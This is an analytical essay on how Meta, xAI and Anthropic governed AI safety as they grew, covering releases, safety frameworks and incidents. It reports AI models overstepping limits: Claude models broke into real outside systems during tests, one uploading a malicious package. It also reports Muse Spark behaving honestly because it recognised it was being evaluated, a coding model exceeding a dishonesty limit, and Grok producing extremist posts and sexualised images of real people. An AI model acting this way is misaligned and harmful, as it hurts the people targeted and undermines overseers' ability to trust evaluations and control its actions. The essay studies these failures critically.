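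LeCun announced in November that he was leaving to start a company to pursue his own research programme. He had been reporting to Wang, whom he later called inexperienced in research, and he told the Financial Times that "you don't tell a researcher what to do". He had also wanted to work on alternatives to language models while Meta was focusing almost entirely on them, so he might well have left even if the publication rules had stayed the same.

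High pay did not guarantee that the new recruits would stay, either. Andrew Tulloch, one of the best-paid researchers at TBD Lab, left in September 2026 after less than a year. Albergotti (2026) reported in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that Tulloch had delayed his departure until Meta launched its new AI assistant. His reasons for leaving are unclear.

### Automating product risk reviews

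Meta checks new features in Instagram, WhatsApp and its other products for risks to privacy, children and the public. For years, human reviewers had to approve significant changes before engineers could release them. Citing internal documents, NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these risk assessments.

Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and usually gets an instant decision. The system lists the risks it has found and the requirements the team must meet, and the team checks that it has met them before launching. A human reviews the project if it raises new risks or the team asks for a human review. The documents also showed that Meta was considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people, and the spread of violent content and falsehoods.

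Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still examine "novel and complex issues", and that it was auditing the automated decisions. Most changes to a large app are routine, and a reviewer who has to approve thousands of them has little time for the few that could hurt somebody. A program also applies its rules more consistently than a person does.

The process is weakest at the start, because the people who want to launch a project also describe it, and a system can route it to an expert only if their description reveals that something about it is new. The old reviewers' independence was valuable partly because they could ask questions that were not on the form. Former employees told NPR that product managers are not privacy experts and that their managers judge them mainly on how quickly they launch. One former executive expected more launches with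 less scrutiny, and therefore more risk.

In October 2025, in the same week that it cut jobs in its AI teams, Meta laid off staff in its risk organisation. It told employees that it needed fewer people because standardised, automated checks now produced more reliable results. With fewer staff, the audits matter more, but Meta has not published their results, so outsiders cannot tell how often the system approved something that a person would have stopped. The risk reviews are mostly separate from the tests of Meta's most advanced models, so a failure in one does not prove a failure in the other.

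Meta cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its staff, in the spring of 2026 and moved another 7,000 employees, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026). Orosz (2026) complained in *Why is Meta destroying its engineering organization?* that the company had also forcibly assigned some engineers to label data. He thought it was demolishing an engineering culture that had worked for two decades.

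Managers considered going further under a plan called Project OT, which would have cut some teams by up to 60% and given their work to AI agents. Stan (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* that Meta cancelled the second round of layoffs after about four months because the agents did not perform well enough. *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), which is based on internal documents, also attributes the cancellation to a rebellion by employees. The failure shows that Meta's leaders, who also decided how much human review the company still needed, overestimated what their AI could do. It does not discredit the automated reviews, because checking a questionnaire against fixed rules is easier for a machine than replacing an engineer.

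### The Muse models

The New York Times reported in March 2026 that Meta had postponed TBD Lab's first model from that month until at least May because it trailed competitors in internal tests. Meta released the model as Muse Spark on 8 April. Quality was also the known reason for the delay of Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro.

Muse Spark was also Meta's first model without open weights, as The Decoder pointed out. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who downloads them can run and alter the model without the developer's permission. People could use Muse Spark only through Meta's own products, apart from selected partners who received private access through an API. Fortune (2026) observed that this made it even more closed than the paid models of Meta's competitors. Later releases varied:

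| Model | Release in 2026 | Who could use it | Safety documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 8 April | Users of Meta AI, and selected partners | Some findings at launch; full report dated 28 April |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July | Closed weights | Evaluation report dated the same day |
| Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | 12 October | Wonder through an API; the stronger Full version only for subscribers to Meta's coding tool | Model card at launch |
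| Muse Spark Open | 15 October | Anyone who accepts the licence can download the weights | Model card at launch; full evaluation report to follow |

In July, Fortune found that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 still trailed Anthropic's and OpenAI's leading models on one coding leaderboard. When Meta released version 1.3 in early September, it said it had drawn level with both companies (Wheatley, 2026, *Meta says it has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI*). Releasing several versions in six months also meant several rounds of safety review.

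Meta expected to spend between $130 billion and $145 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2026, so the stakes for the staff doing this work were high. Wang recalled on the podcast that Susan Li, the chief financial officer, had taken him aside many times at the end of 2025 to tell him that "this model has to work". She was talking about its quality, and nobody has reported that she or anyone else asked for shorter safety tests. But a laboratory given this message would find it hard to recommend a long delay.

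### Better safety documents, with gaps

Meta published a new safety framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, on the day it launched Muse Spark. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta called the framework "significantly updated and more rigorous". The earlier framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and the new one added loss of control.

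Meta published the full safety report 20 days after the model's public launch. Google's first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was much shorter, had been about as late. In the *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta concluded that its safeguards reduced catastrophic risks "to acceptable levels for release in Meta AI".

Apollo Research, which tested the model for Meta, complicated that conclusion when it found that Muse Spark often recognised test scenarios as "alignment traps". The model then reasoned that it should behave honestly because it was being evaluated. Good results in these tests therefore cannot establish that the model is just as honest when nobody is testing it, though it may be. Meta deserves credit for disclosing the finding, which makes its own evidence look weaker.

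By July Meta was publishing the documents on time. In its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), dated the day of the release, Meta disclosed that the model had reached its "high risk" threshold before the company added safeguards, though not for loss of control. It judged that several layers of protection had reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower". Meta disclosed far more here than it had about Llama 4, and critics can now see that the decision to release the model depended on the safeguards.

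Meta had less success in strengthening its safety staff. In June 2026 it hired employees of Virtue AI, a start-up that had worked on security with Anthropic and OpenAI, but by October it was letting them go. In *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026), a spokesman blamed clashing work styles and said that the arrangement "didn't work out as planned", but that the laboratory remained focused on safety, alignment and frontier risk. Meta lost these newly recruited reviewers less than two weeks before it released its most powerful model, though there is no sign that they had objected to a launch.

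### From open release to a mixture

In July 2024 Zuckerberg called open-source AI "the path forward" and argued that it would be safer because many people could examine it. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open. When Muse Spark came out closed, he promised that the family would also include open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

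Zuckerberg returned to the subject in August 2026 in *The Future is for Everyone*, where he named "balance of power as the foundation of safety" and rejected the idea that a few institutions should control superintelligent AI for everyone's protection. That is an argument for giving many people access to AI, which a company can do without releasing the weights. Meta would still control a model that billions of people used for free on its servers.

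Muse Spark Open, released in October, was the second open model in the family, after the much smaller Glimmer, according to AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026). The title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as version 1.2 of Muse Spark, which makes it older than version 1.3 and Muse Wonder. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Wang gave security and performance as the reasons for keeping Wonder closed.

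Releasing the weights of an older model while keeping the newest one closed is a sensible compromise. Meta can see how people misuse a model on its own servers before it gives up control of the weights. The policy also protects the company's investment. Outsiders cannot tell which motive matters more, because caution and commercial interest both favour keeping the best model closed.

Complete safety documents also matter most for the open release, because Meta cannot retrieve weights that people have downloaded. The filters and monitoring on Meta's servers don't apply when a user runs the model at home, and a skilled user can train away many of its refusals. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training for this reason and said that it met the framework's thresholds for release. But Meta promised the full evaluation report only "soon" in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US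 Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). If version 1.2 was as capable before safeguards as version 1.1, the release depended heavily on protections that users could remove, and before releasing the weights Meta should have published its evidence that those protections would hold.

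## xAI: fast growth, two corporate mergers and failures after release

Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023 with 11 researchers. By 2025 it had more than 1,200 employees, although that September it laid off 500 people who labelled training data for its chatbot, Grok. xAI built its first large data centre, Colossus in Memphis, in 122 days. By July 2025 it was training Grok there on 200,000 chips, according to Built In's *With Grok 4, Elon Musk Promises a Smarter, More Capable AI*. In December it bought another building to raise its capacity to nearly two gigawatts. This growth was expensive, and in 2025 the company had an operating loss of $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion, so it needed users and capital.

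In March 2025 xAI bought X, the social network formerly called Twitter, which Elon Musk also owned. In February 2026 his rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI at a valuation of $250 billion, and in June SpaceX listed its shares. Musk renamed the business SpaceXAI in July and SpaceX Super Intelligence in October, but it is still better known as xAI.

### A chatbot that answers in public

People mostly use ChatGPT and Gemini in private, so usually only the user sees a bad answer. On X, anyone can tag Grok under another person's post, and Grok replies publicly. Faulty replies can therefore spread within hours and harm people who have never used Grok.

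xAI presents this as an advantage. In the *Risk Management Framework* that xAI (2025) published in August 2025, it wrote that watching Grok's public conversations on X helps it find and reduce risks faster. OpenAI makes a similar case for iterative deployment. The argument is partly right, since users of X were quick to notice Grok's faults. But noticing a fault does little for a woman whose altered photograph strangers have already saved.

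Building Grok into X also makes it harder to say what counts as a release. xAI can change Grok's behaviour without training a new model. It can instead rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions Grok receives before each conversation. This affects everyone who uses Grok on X at once, though it may look like a small edit to an engineer.

In February 2025, for instance, an employee added an instruction to Grok's prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder and the chief engineer, blamed the change on a recruit from OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI reversed it after users noticed, and said that Musk had not been involved. One person could evidently change Grok's political answers without anyone else's approval.

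### Political claims nobody asked for

On 14 May 2025, Grok began inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI said the next day that someone had bypassed its review process and changed the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, directing Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic. The remarks stopped within about a day.

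xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks so that no employee could change them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. These were sensible remedies, but xAI did not name the person or explain how they had avoided the review. Musk had made similar claims about South Africa himself, so many people suspected that he was involved, though nobody has shown that he was.

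### The antisemitic posts and Grok 4

xAI did publish the prompts, which let outsiders follow what happened next. In early July Musk announced that the company had "improved @Grok significantly", having complained that its answers were too liberal. The new prompt told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July Grok praised Adolf Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the line about political incorrectness that day and temporarily stopped Grok from replying in text.

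The company gave a different cause four days later. It said an update to other code had activated old instructions, which told Grok to match the tone of the posts it was answering and not to worry about offending people. Grok therefore gave extremist replies to extremist posts. The update was active for 16 hours. xAI apologised, deleted the old code, rebuilt the surrounding system and promised to publish the new prompt.

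xAI did not say who had made the update or who had reviewed it. In May it had promised to control edits to the prompt, but this change came through separate code and may have bypassed the new checks. If somebody did review it, a few provocative test posts would probably have exposed the fault. OpenAI had been much more open about its own review that spring, after GPT-4o's flattery.

xAI released its next model, Grok 4, on 9 July, the day after the antisemitic posts, without a system card. It had signed the same reporting promise in Seoul as Google. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the omission "reckless" and asked which tests xAI had run and whether it had run them properly. Boaz Barak, who worked on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Both worked for competitors, though other companies' researchers are also among the few people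 who know what such tests involve.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous abilities, but he gave no results (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). Users soon found that the model sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before responding on political subjects. xAI explained that the model had no opinion of its own and, because it could identify xAI as its maker, looked up what the company or Musk thought. The company corrected this by changing the prompt again.

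xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) came out on 20 August, six weeks after the model, a delay about twice as long as Google's with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Microsoft, which sells access to Grok 4, ran its own tests as well. Microsoft's *Grok 4* catalogue page warns that they found it less aligned than other models Microsoft sells directly, with a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores for resisting misuse. Customers learned more about the model's weaknesses from a reseller than they had from its developer at launch.

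### Sexualised images of real people

In December 2025, xAI built its image-editing tools into X, letting anyone with an account reply to a photograph and ask Grok to alter it. Users began asking it to undress women and put them in bikinis. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December, including 23,000 that appeared to show children.

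Musk suggested that "adversarial hacking" of prompts might sometimes produce unexpected results, and said he was not aware of any naked images of minors. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, describes a fault that the company had known about for months, based on documents and accounts from more than half a dozen former employees. One person who worked on Grok's image generator had often seen requests to undress people since the spring of 2025, and estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of them. A post about the problem had more than 27 million views in June.

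According to the same investigation, xAI had deliberately relaxed its rules. It had first told staff to skip sexual material when labelling data, so that Grok would not learn to produce it, but by the summer it was letting them label AI-made nudes. Musk spent much of his time at the company after leaving government that May, and he pressed managers to increase "user active seconds", the time people spent talking to Grok. Safety staff at X repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce illegal images of children and celebrities.

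X's existing safeguards did not suit the new tools. Its filters found child abuse material mostly by comparing images with a database of known ones, a method that would miss an image Grok had just made. X's safety staff also struggled to find out which xAI team to contact, even though the two companies had merged. This resembles what Vaughan called structural secrecy. But if the former employees are right that managers heard the warnings and went ahead, xAI's conduct is closer to the knowing gamble that Vaughan ruled out for Challenger.

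xAI reacted much more slowly than it had in July. In early January it restricted image generation on X to paying users, which reduced the number of people who could make the images but also charged for the ability. On 14 January X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, and that this applied to paying users too, according to a statement read out on PBS's *When AI harassment goes mainstream*. The Post found that Americans could still make such images in the separate Grok app. California's attorney general sent xAI a cease and desist letter and gave it five days to confirm what it was doing, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*.

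The scandal also brought xAI new users. Grok's average daily downloads were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same days of December. A company that rewards time spent and downloads would have seen those numbers improve during its worst safety failure. Nobody has reported that xAI had a rule requiring it to withdraw the feature even when those numbers were rising.

### The written framework and what xAI did

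xAI was slow to finish its safety rules. In February 2025, xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025) left the limits for dangerous abilities to a later version, and gave one of them as "X%". The company promised that version within three months but took six, and released Grok 4 in the meantime.

The August framework required Grok to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to have a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, which tests whether a model, when pressed to lie, contradicts what it otherwise states. The blog AI Lab Watch called the MASK limit "crazy" in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, and pointed out that xAI had still released a model that exceeded it. That model, the coding model Grok Code Fast 1, had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%.

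xAI apparently thought that the limit mattered less for a coding model. But the framework made no such exception, and xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated six days after the framework, acknowledges that people could also use the model as a general chatbot. A company may reasonably decide that its own limit is badly designed, but it should then change the limit before releasing a model that breaks it.

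The August framework also focused on catastrophes, such as attacks causing more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage. Complying fully with its limits would not have prevented any of Grok's three public failures. Six weeks after Grok praised Hitler, xAI wrote in the same document that its models did not show "high levels of concerning propensities" in real-world use. That may have been accurate for the propensities xAI measured, which were dishonesty and flattery.

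The version that took effect on 30 June 2026 made evaluations "a precondition for release of our models for public use" (xAI, 2026). It also added harmful manipulation to the main risks and required xAI to investigate serious incidents. The four main risks still do not include sexual images of real people, although xAI can add others.

### The safety team and the owner

For most of 2025, xAI's AI safety team had two or three people, two former employees told the Post, compared with dozens at OpenAI and other rivals. A small group of senior staff handled product safety and the model's behaviour. Three of them announced their departures in early December, as image editing was arriving on X.

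Other former employees were harsher. One told The Verge that "Safety is a dead org at xAI", according to *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (February 2026). The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* reports that another said there was "zero safety whatsoever" and that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship. Both spoke anonymously, and "zero safety" is an exaggeration, since xAI did run tests and use filters for weapons questions.

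Musk answered that "everyone's job is safety". He dismissed separate safety departments as powerless bodies that exist to reassure outsiders, and said that Tesla and SpaceX made very safe products without one. He is partly right, since high-reliability organisations also share responsibility widely, but they make clear who takes the final decision. Tesla and SpaceX also answer to regulators, who can order a recall or refuse a launch licence, whereas no official had to approve Grok's image editor.

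Devin Kim, a former engineer, is suing xAI over his dismissal in September 2025. He says that he repeatedly complained about safety and that the company fired him before he could give its leaders a planned presentation on the subject, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). He had worried that Grok would encourage discrimination and spread information about weapons of mass destruction, 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026) reports. Neither xAI nor SpaceX had commented when the lawsuit became public in June 2026. A month before the dismissal, xAI had promised in its framework to protect employees who reported breaches of it, and the case may test whether the company kept that promise.

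The co-founders' departures are weaker evidence about safety. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reports that six of the 12 founders had left by 11 February 2026, including Jimmy Ba, who had led research and safety. Nine of the 11 founders other than Musk had left by mid-March, according to Fortune (2026), and the rest followed that month. One founder left for health reasons and another to start an investment firm, and there were reports of tension over the pace of product development. Musk said some departures were part of a reorganisation to "improve speed of execution". Still, xAI lost nearly everyone who had a founder's standing to disagree with him.

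This matters more at xAI than at OpenAI, whose board can overrule the chief executive on a launch. Musk founded xAI, ran it and controlled the social network that distributed its model, so a reviewer who disagreed with him had nobody to appeal to. Ashley St. Clair, a writer whom users depicted in some of the images, told the Post that Musk had often shown her messages asking engineers to make Grok more "based", slang for unafraid to offend. Her account warrants caution because she was in a custody dispute with him.

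An owner can also influence a product without giving orders. The employee who protected Musk from criticism in February 2025 apparently acted unasked. One person with this much control can stop a harmful feature immediately, but in January 2026 Musk instead spent part of the crisis boasting about Grok's position in the app stores.

### Lawsuits and new safeguards in late 2026

xAI began recruiting more safety staff after the scandal. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April, covers malicious use, loss of control, weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, and so gives far more information than the public had when Grok 4 came out. The next cards were less clearly about safety. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* gives its "primary purpose" as detailing the model's capabilities. The company released Grok 4.7 in September with what Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon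 processing, safety upgrades*, described as safety improvements.

Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies over the images on 23 November. According to KSL's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, Virginia alleges that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature". It also alleges that Grok's published prompt included instructions to "assume good intent" and not to take words such as "teenage" as proof that somebody was under age. xAI replied that sexual content involving minors is "abhorrent", that it had tightened its protections promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it reports offenders to the police.

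New Mexico followed on 1 December with an 83-page complaint that also names Musk personally (Willis, 2026, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children*). The state says that employees, testers and users had repeatedly warned the company, but does not say in its announcement when they did so (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok*).

These are allegations, and the Virginia and Oregon complaints rely heavily on press investigations, so they add little independent evidence for now. But courts can order a company to hand over internal messages, which might show who approved image editing on X and whether anyone had the authority to refuse.

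## Anthropic: growth in a company founded on safety

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 because they wanted to give safety more weight than they thought OpenAI did. Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, became chief executive, and his sister Daniela became president. OpenAI had also started with a public-spirited mission, but safety was the reason Anthropic's founders started a separate company, which makes Anthropic a good test of whether a company can keep to such a mission as it grows.

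Anthropic had 160 employees in July 2023, The New York Times reported. In November 2024 Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the company had grown from about 300 people to 800 earlier that year, and had then slowed down. He thought a company changes at around a thousand employees and wanted to be much more careful about growing after that. Anthropic had about 3,000 employees by June 2026, according to *Anthropic 如何通过战略聚焦与组织文化实现爆发性增长* (2026), on the Chinese business site Huxiu. It had about 5,300 on 30 September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which cites the filing for the company's share offering.

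If both figures for 2026 are right, more than two in five employees had been at the company for less than four months. The investor Paul Kedrosky put the median tenure at roughly nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). Most staff had therefore never worked under the version of the company's safety policy that made it famous.

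Revenue grew even faster, reaching $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier, as Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*. About 80% of it came from customers who pay for what they use, and much of it came without any long-term commitment. Anthropic's own commitments last for years, and a single equipment lease will cost it about $125 billion over five years. This gave Anthropic a strong reason to release competitive models on time, but it also had enough cash to withstand a delay. Mowshowitz (2026) calculated in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that it still held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised.

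### Hiring for the mission

Anthropic gives candidates a separate interview on culture. According to Huxiu, interviewers look for people who put the safety mission first, have little ego and can handle complicated questions, and they try to talk unsuitable candidates out of joining. Amodei spends between a third and 40% of his time on culture. Every two weeks he speaks to the whole staff about the company's direction, and employees can challenge their leaders openly on Slack.

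Huxiu considers this culture the hardest part of Anthropic for rivals to copy. It cites 2021 to 2023 figures showing that 80% of Anthropic's employees were still there two years after joining, compared with 67% at OpenAI. When Meta offered very large pay packages, Anthropic refused to raise salaries and lost only two people, both former Meta employees. These are good results, but the retention figures come from a period when Anthropic had a few hundred employees at most. Employees whose shares are quickly gaining value also have a reason to stay that is unrelated to safety.

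Amodei seems to share that concern. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Amodei worried about people joining for the wrong reasons, and that candidates now faced a blunt interview question about money. Three months later, the share offering created hundreds of millionaires, according to *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down* (Fore, 2026). Kedrosky thinks the speed of hiring raises questions about the culture, and about the gap between employees who got rich from their shares and those who joined too late to do so.

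A culture interview also becomes less informative as the company becomes more desirable as a place to work, because candidates learn what to say. People who join because they accept the founders' reasoning may be slower to question it. Anthropic's open channels for disagreement help only if staff disagree about important things.

### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, before OpenAI or Google had one. It borrowed the idea of biosafety levels, which define how securely a laboratory must handle a dangerous germ. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) set out the safeguards needed for models with a given degree of dangerous ability. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 was for models that could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe, for instance by guiding a person with basic scientific training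 through making a biological weapon.

Staff had to test models at set intervals as training scaled up, with a safety margin so that a model would not pass a threshold between two tests. If a model reached the next level, Anthropic could not release it until the matching protections against misuse and theft were ready, and if necessary had to stop training more powerful models until then. This promise to pause was the most unusual part of the policy, because it applied whether or not any rival stopped too.

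Anthropic first used the stricter safeguards on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Tests had not shown that the model had crossed the ASL-3 threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but staff could no longer rule it out, so they applied ASL-3 as a precaution. Classifiers checked conversations for dangerous material in real time, and the company added more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. Anthropic had prepared early enough that it did not need to postpone the launch.

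About a week before that launch, however, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to be able to stop theft by employees who already had access to the systems that handle the weights. Ryan Greenblatt of the non-profit Redwood Research criticised the change. Protecting a secret from the people who work with it is very hard, so the old requirement may have been unrealistic. Anthropic also changed its rule openly, whereas xAI released a model that broke one of its own. But by Barkett and colleagues' test, a change made just before a company has to comply looks more like drift than learning.

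In February 2026 Anthropic removed its promise to pause. TIME reported that under the new version the company could train a model without first guaranteeing adequate safeguards. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, told the magazine that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" while competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic added that test results were often unclear, that governments had done little, and that no company could realistically build the safeguards for the highest levels alone.

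The company still promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, have outsiders review some of these reports, set public safety goals, and at least match its competitors' precautions. It also promised to delay development if its leaders concluded both that Anthropic was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Chris Painter of METR told TIME that he feared danger could now increase gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

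He is worried about something close to the normalisation of deviance. A fixed threshold is useful when people are under pressure and would prefer to carry on, but Anthropic replaced it with a judgement that those same people make at the time. The condition about leading the race also makes Anthropic's caution depend on its rivals' progress, much as OpenAI's framework lets OpenAI relax a requirement when a rival has weaker safeguards. However, a promise protects nobody if the company does not intend to keep it, and withdrawing it publicly was better than ignoring it in an emergency.

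### The argument for staying at the front

Kaplan's reasoning goes back to the founding of the company. Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI. Many companies and countries can build it, so a careful laboratory that stops leaves the work to others, including authoritarian states. If it continues, it can develop safety methods that others copy, and it can show governments which rules are practical. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes this approach as a middle way between not building the technology and building it too fast.

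In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls the intended effect on competitors a "race to the top". The term means making rivals compete over responsible behaviour, not hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. Recruitment is one way to create that competition. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he writes, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

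The spread of safety frameworks gives him some support. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published one within about eight months of Anthropic's. But governments were asking for such policies at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much Anthropic's example mattered. If competitors did copy Anthropic's promise to pause, they may also copy its decision that such promises are unnecessary.

Amodei admits that a leading company has more influence on the others but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is running two races, one to better safety and one to superintelligence, and draws its rivals into both. He considers even Anthropic's standards far too low, so he doesn't think the safety gains justify the faster race to superintelligence. He also points out that a company can still set an example from second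 place, as Amodei concedes.

A reader's comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a numerical case for Anthropic. If AI has about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly, and a 60% chance if someone else does, then Anthropic stopping alone would lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points.

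The calculation is correct, but it assumes that Anthropic's choice doesn't affect the speed of the race. If Anthropic's departure slowed the others down enough to raise their chances above 80%, leaving would be the better choice. Nobody knows these numbers, and the people at Anthropic who have to estimate them benefit greatly if the answer is to stay. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, having fewer teams usually reduces the risk, but the model doesn't allow one team to improve another's standards, as Amodei thinks Anthropic does.

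Other critics, such as Eli Lifland, want everyone to stop. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo set up after leaving OpenAI. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to allow time to negotiate an international agreement, and resume slowly only if the negotiations failed. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Lifland's plan leaves open what one company should do if the others refuse to take part.

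### Holding back Claude and Mythos

According to a 2024 profile in TIME, Anthropic had finished training the first version of Claude by the summer of 2022, but Amodei chose to run more safety tests instead of releasing it, partly because he feared starting a dangerous race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Claude did not reach the public until March 2023. Amodei told TIME that the delay was probably the right decision but not a clear-cut one.

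Anthropic's restraint in 2022 probably cost it a lot of money, since it may have given up the position that ChatGPT went on to occupy. It delayed the race by only a few months, which supporters of Anthropic's present strategy can take as proof that restraint by one company achieves little. The decision is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do with $16 billion in half-yearly revenue, because in 2022 it was a small research company with few customers to disappoint.

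The better evidence from Anthropic since it grew is its handling of Claude Mythos, a model that was exceptionally good at finding security flaws. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*, in 2026 Anthropic did not release the model widely and instead used it with partners to find and repair weaknesses in their software. This staged release gave defenders a head start and gave Anthropic a privileged relationship with some large customers, so caution also served its business interests.

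By November Anthropic had turned the restriction into a standing arrangement. It released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model. Anyone could use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in those fields had to apply for Mythos. This arrangement is more flexible than a single decision to release or withhold a model, but the public's safety depends on Fable's filters and on how carefully Anthropic checks applicants.

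The company has also lost business over its principles. In 2026 the Trump administration wanted it to remove some of its limits on government use of its models. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk. Huxiu puts the value of the contract Anthropic gave up at $200 million. That was small relative to the company's revenue, but the label could have driven away many other customers.

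### Break-ins during tests

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models that they were working in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*).

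In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic put part of the blame on the models, which had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. But the organisation had failed first, because evidently nobody checked in time that the network matched the description in the instructions.

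Staff also discovered the break-ins late. The company's disclosures were spread over nearly six weeks, so it probably did not know the full extent of the problem when it made the first one. The accidents happened during safety tests, as OpenAI's had in July, so a strong commitment to testing did not ensure that people ran the tests safely.

Anthropic published an account criticising its own models a few weeks before its share offering, when it had strong reasons to stay silent. This reflects well on its culture. It is less clear whether a smaller Anthropic would have avoided the misconfiguration. Growth brings more tests, more test environments and more people who did not set them up, but Anthropic has not linked the misconfiguration to any of these.

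### More work than people can read

In *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), the company's researchers found that by August, interactive AI agents directed by staff were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Anthropic was also producing more code per person, and when the researchers followed the same employees over time, each person's output rose as they adopted new AI tools.

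This makes human attention the scarce resource. At six to one, an employee who took ten minutes to check each hour of an agent's work would have no time for anything else. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Staff have responded by building tools that summarise the agents' work and by monitoring whole pipelines instead of individual results.

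A good monitoring tool may well catch more faults than a tired person reading code. But the person then sees only what the tool reports, and if another AI model does the checking, it may share the blind spots of the model that wrote the code. There is also a risk, similar to the one Vaughan described at NASA, that reading code will seem less necessary each time unread code causes no visible trouble. According to Franzen, Anthropic warned investors in its filing that human reviewers may be unable to keep up with the speed and complexity of autonomous systems.

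The company is also hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff, and hiring managers increasingly look for judgement and autonomy, which reviewers need. But people usually acquire such judgement by doing junior work, so Anthropic may eventually find it harder to replace its experienced reviewers.

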